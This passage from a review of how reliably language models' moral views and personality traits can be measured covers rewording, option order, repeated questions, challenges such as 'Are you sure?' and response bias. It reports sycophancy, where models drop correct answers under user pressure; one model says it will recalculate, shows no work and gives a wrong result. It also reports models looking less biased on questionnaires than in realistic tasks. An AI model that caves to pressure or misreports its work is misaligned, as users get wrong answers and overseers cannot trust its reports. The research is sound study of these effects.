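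Most models did better when the options were swapped, with more than 70% of answers unchanged. But a model that always answers yes would pass that test perfectly and fail on negated statements, where a consistent respondent has to switch from yes to no. Ten of the 15 models did about as well as random answering on negated statements, or worse. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 60% on every check of labels, order and negation. Telling a model that it was "a normal person", or giving it a specific personality, made its answers to negated statements less consistent on average.

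These models are long out of date, and the largest open one had only 13 billion parameters. Shu and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that people would give the same answers to every version. The negation check is still useful because it takes little effort and detects a fault that repetition and reordering miss.

### Three questionnaires and 17 models

Jung and colleagues did collect human answers. They gave 17 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, three questionnaires developed for people:

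- The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements about women and men.
- The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight items about Black people in American society.
- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

Each item went into a separate prompt, and each model answered everything five times at its default temperature.

The researchers then changed the final colon to a question mark, reversed the order of the answer options, or reworded every item. GPT-5 drafted the rewordings. Two people, one with a background in psychology and the other a native English speaker, corrected the drafts separately and then agreed on a final text. Some rewordings still changed the meaning, as in the item about justice. Another item's claim that "many women" seek special favours became a claim that some women may do so, which is easier to accept.

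Jung and colleagues expected that rewording would change some human answers too, so they gave both versions to 144 people in the United States and used the spread in their consistency as a baseline. The table shows the share of answers that stayed exactly the same, averaged over all 17 models.

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon to question mark | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
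| Items reworded | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Answer options reversed | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Jung and colleagues call the reliability moderate overall. They consider it acceptable for rewording but low for reversed options, even though the averages are almost the same, because they applied a different standard to each. For rewording, a model only had to fall within the human range. For reversal, they expected nearly all answers to stay the same, since earlier research had found that option order has little effect on people.

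The human range was a lenient standard. Its lower limit was the usual cutoff for outliers, the first quartile minus 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. If people's consistency followed a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 250 would fall below that limit, so a model could be less consistent than almost everyone and still pass. Gemma 3 1B and 4B failed even this standard on the racism scale in all five runs. However, people answered both versions in one session and may have remembered their first answers, which would make the human baseline stricter.

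The study reports no results for an identical prompt, although some answers would change between runs anyway. The change of punctuation gives a rough upper limit on that noise, since it includes the noise and any effect of the punctuation itself. Comparing it with the other changes suggests that models differ in why their answers move:

| Model and questionnaire | Punctuation changed | Items reworded | Options reversed |
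|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sexism | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 1B, racism | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sexism | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, racism | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, morality | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Qwen 2.5 7B kept nearly all its answers when the punctuation changed but changed four fifths of them when the options were reversed, so the order clearly mattered. Gemma 3 1B scored zero, as would a model that always picked the first option listed. Reversing the options changed only slightly more of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers than changing the punctuation did, so much of its apparent sensitivity to order may be ordinary variation between runs, which averaging would reduce.

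### Scores that didn't match behaviour

Jung and colleagues also compared the scores with what the models did in realistic tasks. They left out one of the 17 models, Centaur, because it didn't follow the instructions well enough.

The researchers measured sexism by having each model write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women with matching ages and occupations, then counting gender-stereotyped words. They measured racism by having Black and white users ask where to live in ten American cities, then comparing how well off the recommended neighbourhoods were. For morality, they asked for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice supported the relevant value. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample of 100.

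Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (correlation 0.47). But none of the scores predicted behaviour in the tasks. The correlations were weakly positive at best and negative for sexism and racism, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to do worse in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters had the most stereotyped wording on average.

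Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The closed answer format could also play a part. For racism, model size is another possible explanation. The gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users was almost zero for Gemma 3 1B, and it grew from 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B. A small model that has learned little about Chicago's neighbourhoods can't steer white users to the richer ones, whatever its biases. If larger models also give more acceptable answers to a racism questionnaire, size alone could produce the negative correlation. Whatever the cause, someone who used the questionnaire to choose the fairer housing adviser would often choose the less fair model.

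### Moral dilemmas in several wordings

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) tested 28 models on 1,367 moral scenarios. In about half, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The others were hard cases, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each scenario was written in three phrasings, each with two option orders, and the models answered each of the six versions several times at temperature 1.

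Their consistency measure separates two reasons why a model's answers might be split:

$$C = 1-\left(H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z=1}^{K} H(p_z)\right)$$

Here $p_z$ is the distribution of answers to version $z$, $\bar p$ is the average over all $K$ versions, and $H$ is entropy in bits, which is 0 for a certain choice and 1 for an even split between two options. Suppose one model picks the first action 99% of the time under one wording and 1% of the time under another, while a second model picks it half the time under both. Both average 50–50, but $C$ is 0.08 for the first model, whose answer depends on the wording, and 1 for the second, which is undecided under either wording. On the clear-cut scenarios, Scherrer and colleagues found the first pattern in OpenAI's smallest models, which were certain but inconsistent, and the second in the smallest models from Google and BigScience, which were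 consistent but uncertain.

Most of the models chose the better action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the hard ones, but GPT-4 and six others had a clear preference even in most of the hard cases, with average splits of about 80 to 20.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write questions on more than 300 topics, with several paraphrases of each, and compared models with 81 people who answered every paraphrase of their questions. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. They were also much more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. The researchers manually checked 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and removed only three for changing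 the meaning.

However, the scoring probably favoured the models. Moore and colleagues used the probabilities that models gave to each option, but had only final answers from people. If a model's support for legal euthanasia falls from 55% to 45%, its most likely answer changes, but the model is still scored as almost fully consistent. A person who switches from yes to no is scored as completely inconsistent, even if they were just as unsure. Comparing people's answers with answers sampled from the models would be fairer.

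### Reversing the order of moral violations

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the effect of option order on five newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They described two acts that violated different moral principles and asked the model which was worse. The seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, form 21 possible pairs. The researchers built six sets of 21 pairs, from severe violations to mild ones, and presented every pair in both orders.

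They read the probability of each answer directly from the first token, with reasoning switched off, so sampling noise, which complicates Jung and colleagues' results, can't explain a change. If the choices in a set didn't contradict one another, they ranked its principles by how many others each one beat.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the contradictions that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons (five models on six sets each). The four exceptions were three of GPT-5.2's sets and one of DeepSeek's. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care moved from the worst of the seven to the second least bad.

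Changing a single choice out of 21 is usually enough to alter a ranking. If each choice independently had a 9% chance of changing, about 13% of sets, or four in 30, would stay the same. The result of 26 in 30 is therefore compatible with stable answers to most individual pairs. Some changes were much larger, as in Grok's case, but the share of choices that changed would better measure the typical effect.

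Once Wasson and colleagues averaged the probabilities over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people in an earlier study had. This doesn't show that the models value care most, because human raters judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every set.

### How stable people's moral judgments are

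Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. They asked again six to eight days later, changing only the characters' names. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On a seven-point scale, 49% of ratings changed, by almost two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse.

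Few of these changes seem to reflect careful reconsideration. When the researchers asked a third time, people who had changed a rating before were more likely to change again. Participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire isn't perfectly stable in people either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 for its five scales in one study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another.

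About half of people's ratings changed when they answered the same question again, so it isn't alarming in itself that models gave exactly the same answer to about 60% of Jung and colleagues' reworded items. But the human figures don't show how people would respond to Wasson and colleagues' reversals. People answered again after a week with the options in the same order, whereas the models answered again with no delay and the order reversed. For a direct comparison, the same people would need to judge each pair in both orders.

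### When people show the same effects

People's moral judgments also depend on the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it unsettled whether the effects are larger in models. One could object that psychologists attribute values to people despite these effects, so they should not demand more from models. Whether this objection succeeds depends on the size and direction of the effects and the purpose of the measurement.

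Effect sizes in people and models are comparable only if both face the same change. The objection is fairly strong for rewording, where most models fell within the human range, although that range was wide. It is weak for reversed options in a model like Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept 19% of its answers after a change that hardly affects people. Order is less of a concern for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a change of punctuation altered about as many of its answers.

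The direction of the changes matters because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to the 22 sexism items move by one point on the 0-to-5 scale. If each moves up or down at random, the average score typically shifts by about 0.13. If they all move up, it shifts by 0.4. In both cases 60% of the answers are unchanged, so that percentage alone can't be used to tell whether the score is biased. Survey researchers can give each option order to half of their respondents so that the effects largely cancel in the average. If a model is tested with only one order, the full bias remains in the score, and repeating the prompt doesn't reduce it.

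How much error is acceptable depends on what the judgments are used for. An order effect that shifts every model's score equally does no harm if the aim is to rank the models. It is a serious fault in a system that helps decide which patient gets a kidney, because the recommendation should not depend on whose name comes first, even if doctors are also swayed by order. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that people's repeated choices between kidney patients were unstable, and warns that AI tools built on such choices may not match people's values.

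Researchers who want to predict what advice users will get need to include variation between wordings, because users phrase their questions in many ways. They then have to decide how common each wording is. Scherrer and colleagues gave their six versions equal weight, but note that other weights could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

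## Asking again within the same conversation

Users who want a second answer often ask again in the conversation they already have open. Because the model can then see its first answer, the errors in the two answers may be related. For marks with the same error variance $\mathrm{Var}(E)$ on both occasions, the correlation between the first and second asking is

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Cov}(E_1,E_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

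In fresh contexts the covariance between the errors is zero, so $r$ equals the reliability. For the essay marker, with a true-score variance of 6 and an error variance of 2, that is 0.75. If the second mark repeats most of the first mark's error, so that the errors correlate at 0.8, $r$ rises to 7.6/8, or 0.95, even though each mark still has an error variance of 2. If the first mark pushes the second away from it, the covariance is negative and $r$ falls below 0.75.

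### Four ways a first answer can affect the second

- The model can copy. It gave an essay a 7 and gives a 7 again, although a fresh run might have given a 5.
- It can treat the repeat as a hint. A user asks for 17 × 24, gets 408, and asks again without comment. People rarely repeat a question that they consider settled, so a model trained on human conversation may produce a different number.
- It can yield to doubt. The user writes "I don't think that's right", and the model changes 408 to 418 without recalculating.
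- Its answer can drift because of the material in between. A model rates itself 2 out of 5 for worrying, discusses a user's anxieties for twenty turns, and then rates itself 4.

Researchers can separate these effects by editing the transcript. Hiding the first answer prevents the model from copying it, deleting the objection removes the pressure to yield, and replacing the middle of the conversation shows how much that part affected the later answer.

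### Memory effects in people

Survey researchers face a similar problem. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. Sixty percent succeeded, but some would have picked the same answer without remembering it. By comparing people who said they remembered with people who said they didn't, the researchers estimated the part due to memory at 17%. People also like to appear consistent, which strengthens the memory effect and inflates test-retest correlations.

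People forget their earlier survey answers over time. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite an older study in which about 70% of people correctly repeated their answer after nine minutes and 40% after two weeks. In their own panel, recall was considerably lower after four months, and they judged the risk of error from memory to be low.

A model's first answer doesn't fade while it remains in the context, but researchers can delete it completely. Schwarz and colleagues could only try to disrupt people's memory with a one-minute grammar task, which had no effect.

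### How strongly the first answer holds

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this advantage in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then prompted it again for a final choice. The second prompt showed or hid the first choice and included advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with that choice, disagreed with it or was blanked out.

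Averaged over all the advice, the model changed 13.1% of its first answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it couldn't. With the advice blanked out, it changed none of the visible answers and, judging from the published averages, about 12% of the hidden ones, which is roughly the ordinary variation between runs. Showing the model its first answer therefore raised agreement from about 88% to 100% without giving it any new information about the city.

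Simple copying doesn't fully explain why models repeat their earlier answers. Kumaran and colleagues asked a model to pick the even number, then sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answer, so it was still processing the question. But the right answer was obvious in that task. Copying could matter more when a mistake is hard to detect from the question alone, as with an obscure city's latitude.

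A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open-weight models assigned up to 26% more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that some newer models change their answers even less often. They replayed a question and the model's answer, then asked the model for a final answer "to settle it one way or the other". On the longest arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers, whereas fresh answers would have differed 27% to 41% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26%.

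Even an unusual answer tends to persist. For some moral questions, the researchers inserted into the transcript the verdict that a model gave less often. Models then switched to their usual verdict about 42% of the time, or about 31% when the inserted verdict came with a written rationale. In a fresh run, they would have given the usual verdict 79% of the time. An accidental first answer can therefore look like a settled view if the only retest is in the same conversation.

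These results also suggest that most of these models don't treat a request to answer again as a strong sign that their first answer was wrong. However, the request included a reason for asking again, and a model might respond differently without one.

### "Are you sure?"

Early studies found that models readily changed their answers when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) describes the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, in which Laban and colleagues gave ten models questions from seven classification tasks and then asked "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers. Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They traced it partly to training, because people and the automated systems trained on their ratings sometimes preferred agreeable answers to correct ones.

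Huang and Zhang found quite different results for recent models. They tested eleven models on moral questions and subtracted the changes that occurred without a challenge. On average across ten of the models, "Are you sure?" raised the share of changed answers by no more than three percentage points. Stronger objections that named no alternative raised it by 7.5 to 8.8 points, and a user's opposing opinion raised it by 12 to 13. GPT-6 Astra, the eleventh model, changed two of 24,000 answers, both after "Are you sure?".

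These effects varied widely between questions. An opposing opinion and a mild objection each had an effect nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's fresh answers were closely divided than on questions where they all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, an opposing opinion added 25.5 points overall but 91.7 on the ten most evenly divided questions. Repeating a question in fresh contexts can therefore show where a user's pressure is most likely to change the model's answer.

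Models also differ in which challenges move them. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated an opposing opinion but 4.7 when the user wrote "I don't think your answer is right." The corresponding figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 13.1 and 21.7. These two tendencies hardly correlate across models, and a single sycophancy score would combine them.

Small changes to the script also affect how often models give in. In tests of small open models, Gupta and colleagues found that naming an alternative answer in the objection made models adopt it 14 to 50 percentage points more often. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the question raised the rate of giving in by 19 points for one model and lowered it by 8 points for another.

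### Justified corrections and unjustified reversals

A changed answer can be an improvement, so researchers need to know whether the first answer was right. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, recorded this for four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. The table shows how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right.

| Model | Right to wrong, "Are you sure?" | Wrong to right, "Are you sure?" | Right to wrong, "You are wrong!" | Wrong to right, "You are wrong!" |
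|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 11 of 69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 11 of 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 11 of 67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 18 of 127 |

The study had no control without a challenge, but ordinary variation between runs should produce about as many losses as gains, because it doesn't change expected accuracy. Claude's nine losses and ten gains after "Are you sure?" fit that pattern. GPT-5.2's 72 losses and six gains don't, and neither do Claude's 93 losses and 11 gains after "You are wrong!".

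Saadat and Nemzer's summary score discards this information. It awards two points if both answers are right and one if only one is, so it equals the average of the accuracies before and after the challenge. A model that corrects an error gets the same credit as one that abandons a right answer.

A user's doubt can also be evidence. If another source is right 70% of the time on a two-option question, a model that is 75% confident should lower its confidence to about 56% after the source disagrees, and keep its answer:

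$$\frac{0.75\times0.30}{0.75\times0.30+0.25\times0.70}=0.56.$$

Gemma should switch answers only if its confidence in the first was below 70%. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, when the first answer was hidden, it switched more often than not unless its confidence exceeded 96%. Even when the prompt described the adviser as no better than chance, the threshold was 77%.

When challenged on Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated. It showed calculations in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded challenges. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the user gave an opposing opinion. In one case, it correctly said that a number was smaller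 than 93.5. When the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate carefully but showed no calculation, reported 94, and switched to "larger".

Some studies measure only harmful changes, from a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an argument for a wrong option after the models had answered correctly. The share of answers that changed ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Telling the models that they had written the argument themselves raised the share by 7.1 points on average. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on this test, even if it also refused to correct its errors. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) found that a model that changes its answers readily may be no better at telling which ones need correcting.

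*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that simple objections to a model's answer led to the most corrections of wrong answers, while objections with citations led to the most reversals of right ones. According to Gupta and colleagues, the citations were fake.

### The effect of the conversation in between

A model's answers can be consistent across separate conversations and still drift within one. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and complete a questionnaire about their symptoms. Over 50 separate conversations, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 2% to 4% of the mean for five of six models. But after nine exchanges of neutral dialogue, scores rose in four of the five models tested.

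Drift doesn't always appear in self-reports. In *Stable Personas* (2026), self-report scores rose by at most 0.20 points between turns 6 and 18, although observers' ratings of the most intense personas fell.

Pressure from a user can affect a model's answers even after it stops. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) gave three small models the same final request, to answer from their own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. One model answered 42 of 46 questions correctly after a neutral exchange, but only 16 after a user had pressed it to change its answer. The other two also did worse after pressure, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

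Ordinary conversation can also affect a model's answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) compared Llama 3.1's answers to questions that came up in more than one of 100 conversations. Some questions received different kinds of answers in different conversations, and this was generally more common when each conversation kept to a single topic.

### PERSIST and the order of questions

When a questionnaire is given in one conversation, the model answers each new item with its earlier answers in context. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025; accepted for AAAI 2026) studied this with a test framework called PERSIST. The study used two human questionnaires with five-point scales. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Short Dark Triad has 27 on manipulativeness,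 narcissism and psychopathy.

The models answered one item at a time with a single digit. In the main experiment, the researchers put the items in 250 random orders and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They also had a model write 100 paraphrases of each item, which two of the researchers checked and improved. The temperature was 0 except in the reasoning experiments, where it was 0.6. They calculated the standard deviation of each item's answers across runs.

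| Change | Effect on the variability of answers |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Lower |
| Reasoning, or more of it | Higher in most comparisons |
| Paraphrasing instead of reordering | No clear change in 19 models below 50 billion parameters, higher in four larger ones |
| Keeping the conversation history | Higher in the 19 smaller models, lower in the four larger ones |
| Items adapted to language models | No clear change |
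| Persona | Lower for a Buddhist monk or teacher, higher for a schizophrenia profile, no clear change for an antisocial one |

The abstract makes these results sound worse than they are. It says that conversation history can increase variability but leaves out the opposite result for the larger models. It also says that misaligned personas were significantly more variable, which was true of only one of the two that the researchers tested.

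The number of models also differs between the abstract and the methods section. The abstract gives 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The methods section gives 29 models with up to 671 billion, and it lists all 29, including two closed Claude models of unknown size. The experiments on size, paraphrasing and history used only 23 of them, because the researchers used the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models only to study reasoning.

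The best-known finding is that standard deviations exceeded 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, but the evidence for it is limited. The main experiment included only one model of that size, Llama 3.1 405B. The two 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so their answers also varied because of sampling.

An item would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if the model gave an answer one point away from its usual one in one run out of ten. If these changes were independent across items, they would largely cancel, and a trait score averaged over nine items would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. But the changes may be correlated, because one early answer can influence many later ones.

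The finding about conversation history is also less general than its p-values suggest. Tosato and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the four larger models, but their test can't give a p-value below 0.125 with only four data points. They must have treated individual questions as the data points, so the result is strong evidence about those four models but weak evidence about large models in general.

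Larger models may answer more steadily because they use their earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, which would make a questionnaire look more reliable without making it more accurate. Tosato and colleagues also note that larger models gave more extreme scores, which leave less room for variation.

Reasoning raised variability while making each final digit more certain, much as it seems to for judges. But reasoning doesn't necessarily make models easier to sway. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), reasoning models gave in to users less than other models in the same family did.

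Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Their experiments don't test that explanation, and the finding that larger models vary less is some evidence against it.

### Choosing between fresh and shared contexts

Fresh contexts are the right design for estimating how reliable a judge is, or how a model's answers to a question are distributed. For a questionnaire, that means giving each item its own conversation, so that no answer can influence another.

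Asking again within the same conversation is useful for testing how a model behaves in real use, such as whether an AI tutor keeps a correct solution when a student objects. The control should be the same transcript without the objection, and the test should include problems that the tutor first got wrong. If users will see the questions in different orders, the test should vary the order too.

The two designs can also be combined. Huang and Zhang sent each saved transcript as a separate request, so they could repeat the second answer independently while holding the first fixed. Replaying one transcript many times has the same limit as repeating one wording, so predicting results across users requires replaying many different conversations.

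## Response habits that look like stable traits

A model may favour one end of the answer scale on every run, even when each question has a fresh context, and a retest can make this habit look like a stable trait.

### Reverse-keyed items

Personality questionnaires usually measure a trait with both forward-keyed items, where agreement raises the score, and reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers it. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. If answers run from 1 to 5, the scorer converts an answer of $x$ to a reverse-keyed item into $6-x$.

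Suppose a model answers 4 to both statements on every run. Its answers are perfectly repeatable, but they contradict each other. A test made up only of items like the first would give it a neuroticism score of 4, and a test made up only of items like the second would give it a 2. With a midpoint of 3, the two answers yield separate estimates of the trait and the bias:

$$\hat\theta = 3+\frac{4-4}{2}=3, \qquad \hat b=\frac{4+4}{2}-3=+1.$$

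The model scores as average in neuroticism, with a habit of answering one point too high. A respondent with a neuroticism of 4 and no such habit would have answered 4 and 2.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, using a 50-item questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. Their measure of "agree bias" is exactly twice $\hat b$. People averaged close to zero, and GPT-4 scored 0.6. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, so those two models' answers were about three quarters of a point too high. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of the people.

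### Trait variance and bias variance

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, extended this approach from single models to the differences between models. They write respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint, $\theta_i$ the trait, $b_i$ the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items, so it changes the direction of the trait's effect but not of the bias. Averaged over many items, the raw answers come to

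$$F_i=\theta_i+b_i, \qquad R_i=2m-\theta_i+b_i$$

for forward and reverse items respectively. The covariance of the two averages across respondents is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F,R)=\mathrm{Cov}(\theta+b,\,-\theta+b)=\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2,$$

because the two terms that mix trait and bias cancel out. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages rise together. A positive correlation therefore means that bias variance exceeds trait variance.

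If trait and bias are also unrelated and the noise is negligible, the correlation $\rho$ gives the share of variance due to bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory, the IPIP-NEO-300, to 56 models and treated each model as one respondent. Forty-six were open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The models answered each item in a fresh context at temperature 0. The inventory has 60 items per trait, 40% to 60% of them reverse-keyed. The researchers compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same inventory.

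| Trait | Models | Models whose answers varied | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The table shows the correlations between forward and reverse averages. The third column leaves out five models that answered all 300 items with the same number, and the correlations remain clearly positive without them.

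According to the formula, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between all 56 models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. These percentages are calculated from the correlations, so they add no separate evidence. They also describe a particular set of models, and half of the open models in it have about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer.

More capable models had less bias, though model size alone had a weak effect. Among the open models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it wasn't statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness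 and extraversion.

Meyer and colleagues prefer to compare models with the average human profile because, they argue, averaging removes the noise in individual people's answers. In that comparison, even the proprietary models look consistently more biased than people. However, averaging thousands of people also cancels real biases in opposite directions, so comparing models with the median person seems fairer. By that standard, the best models are close to people on some traits.

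### Why reverse-keyed items lower apparent reliability

The second part of the study added 24 measures of risk preference, which 1,507 people had also completed. Some were questionnaires, and others were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Choice tasks can also have reverse-keyed problems, where the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B. A model that always picks B then looks cautious on some problems and reckless on others.

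Across all 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items almost completely predicted how reliable the models looked. Its correlation with the average inter-item correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average inter-item correlation was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average inter-item correlation fell to about zero.

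The measurement model predicts this pattern. After the scorer recodes the reverse items, two items with the same keying share both trait and bias, so their covariance is $\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2$. For two items with opposite keying it is $\sigma_\theta^2-\sigma_b^2$. If a share $p$ of many items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance is roughly

$$\sigma_\theta^2+(1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2.$$

The table applies this to two invented groups, with each item's total variance set to 1 and bias shares in the range that Meyer and colleagues found.

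| Group | Trait variance | Bias variance | No reverse items | 20% reverse | 50% reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the models | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Like the people | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

When no items are reverse-keyed, the group with weaker trait differences looks twice as consistent as the other group. Reliability can even be negative on a short balanced instrument, because for each item, the oppositely keyed items outnumber the other items keyed the same way by one. In the study, alpha fell to −0.52 on one task.

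The pattern held for small and large models and in all ten ways Meyer and colleagues presented the questions, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the positive correlations on the personality inventory, which barely changed when the researchers used only reverse items without negations. Reversing the answer scale for every item didn't help either. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for half of the items, which might separate trait from bias without requiring new statements, but they haven't tested this.

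The choice of test items can change a model's measured profile. A model that answers 4 to every item looks anxious on a forward-keyed test and calm on a reverse-keyed one. Proprietary models' profiles shifted about half as much between the two kinds of item as those of open models. The shifts were generally larger for risk than for personality.

### Acquiescence and other habits

The biases in this study were stable within each model, but some models favoured high answers and others low ones. Acquiescence would push all the models in the same direction, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that acquiescence or training models to please users explains the result.

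Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also rejected acquiescence, concluding that models answering in English tend to say "no" regardless of what that answer means. Five models classified thousands of legal texts under several wordings of the same question. When a neutral question such as "valid or void?" became a yes-or-no question, the models chose the second option, now "no", 31% to 203% more often. But the neutral question always listed the two options in the same order, so a position bias in the original answers could explain the change.

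Comparing the opposite questions "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" is a better test, for the same reason that reverse-keyed items are useful. A model with no preference for either word should say "yes" to exactly one of them for each text, so its two shares should add up to 100%. Braun's published counts for English give the following:

| Model | "Yes" to "agree?" | "Yes" to "disagree?" | Total |
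|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

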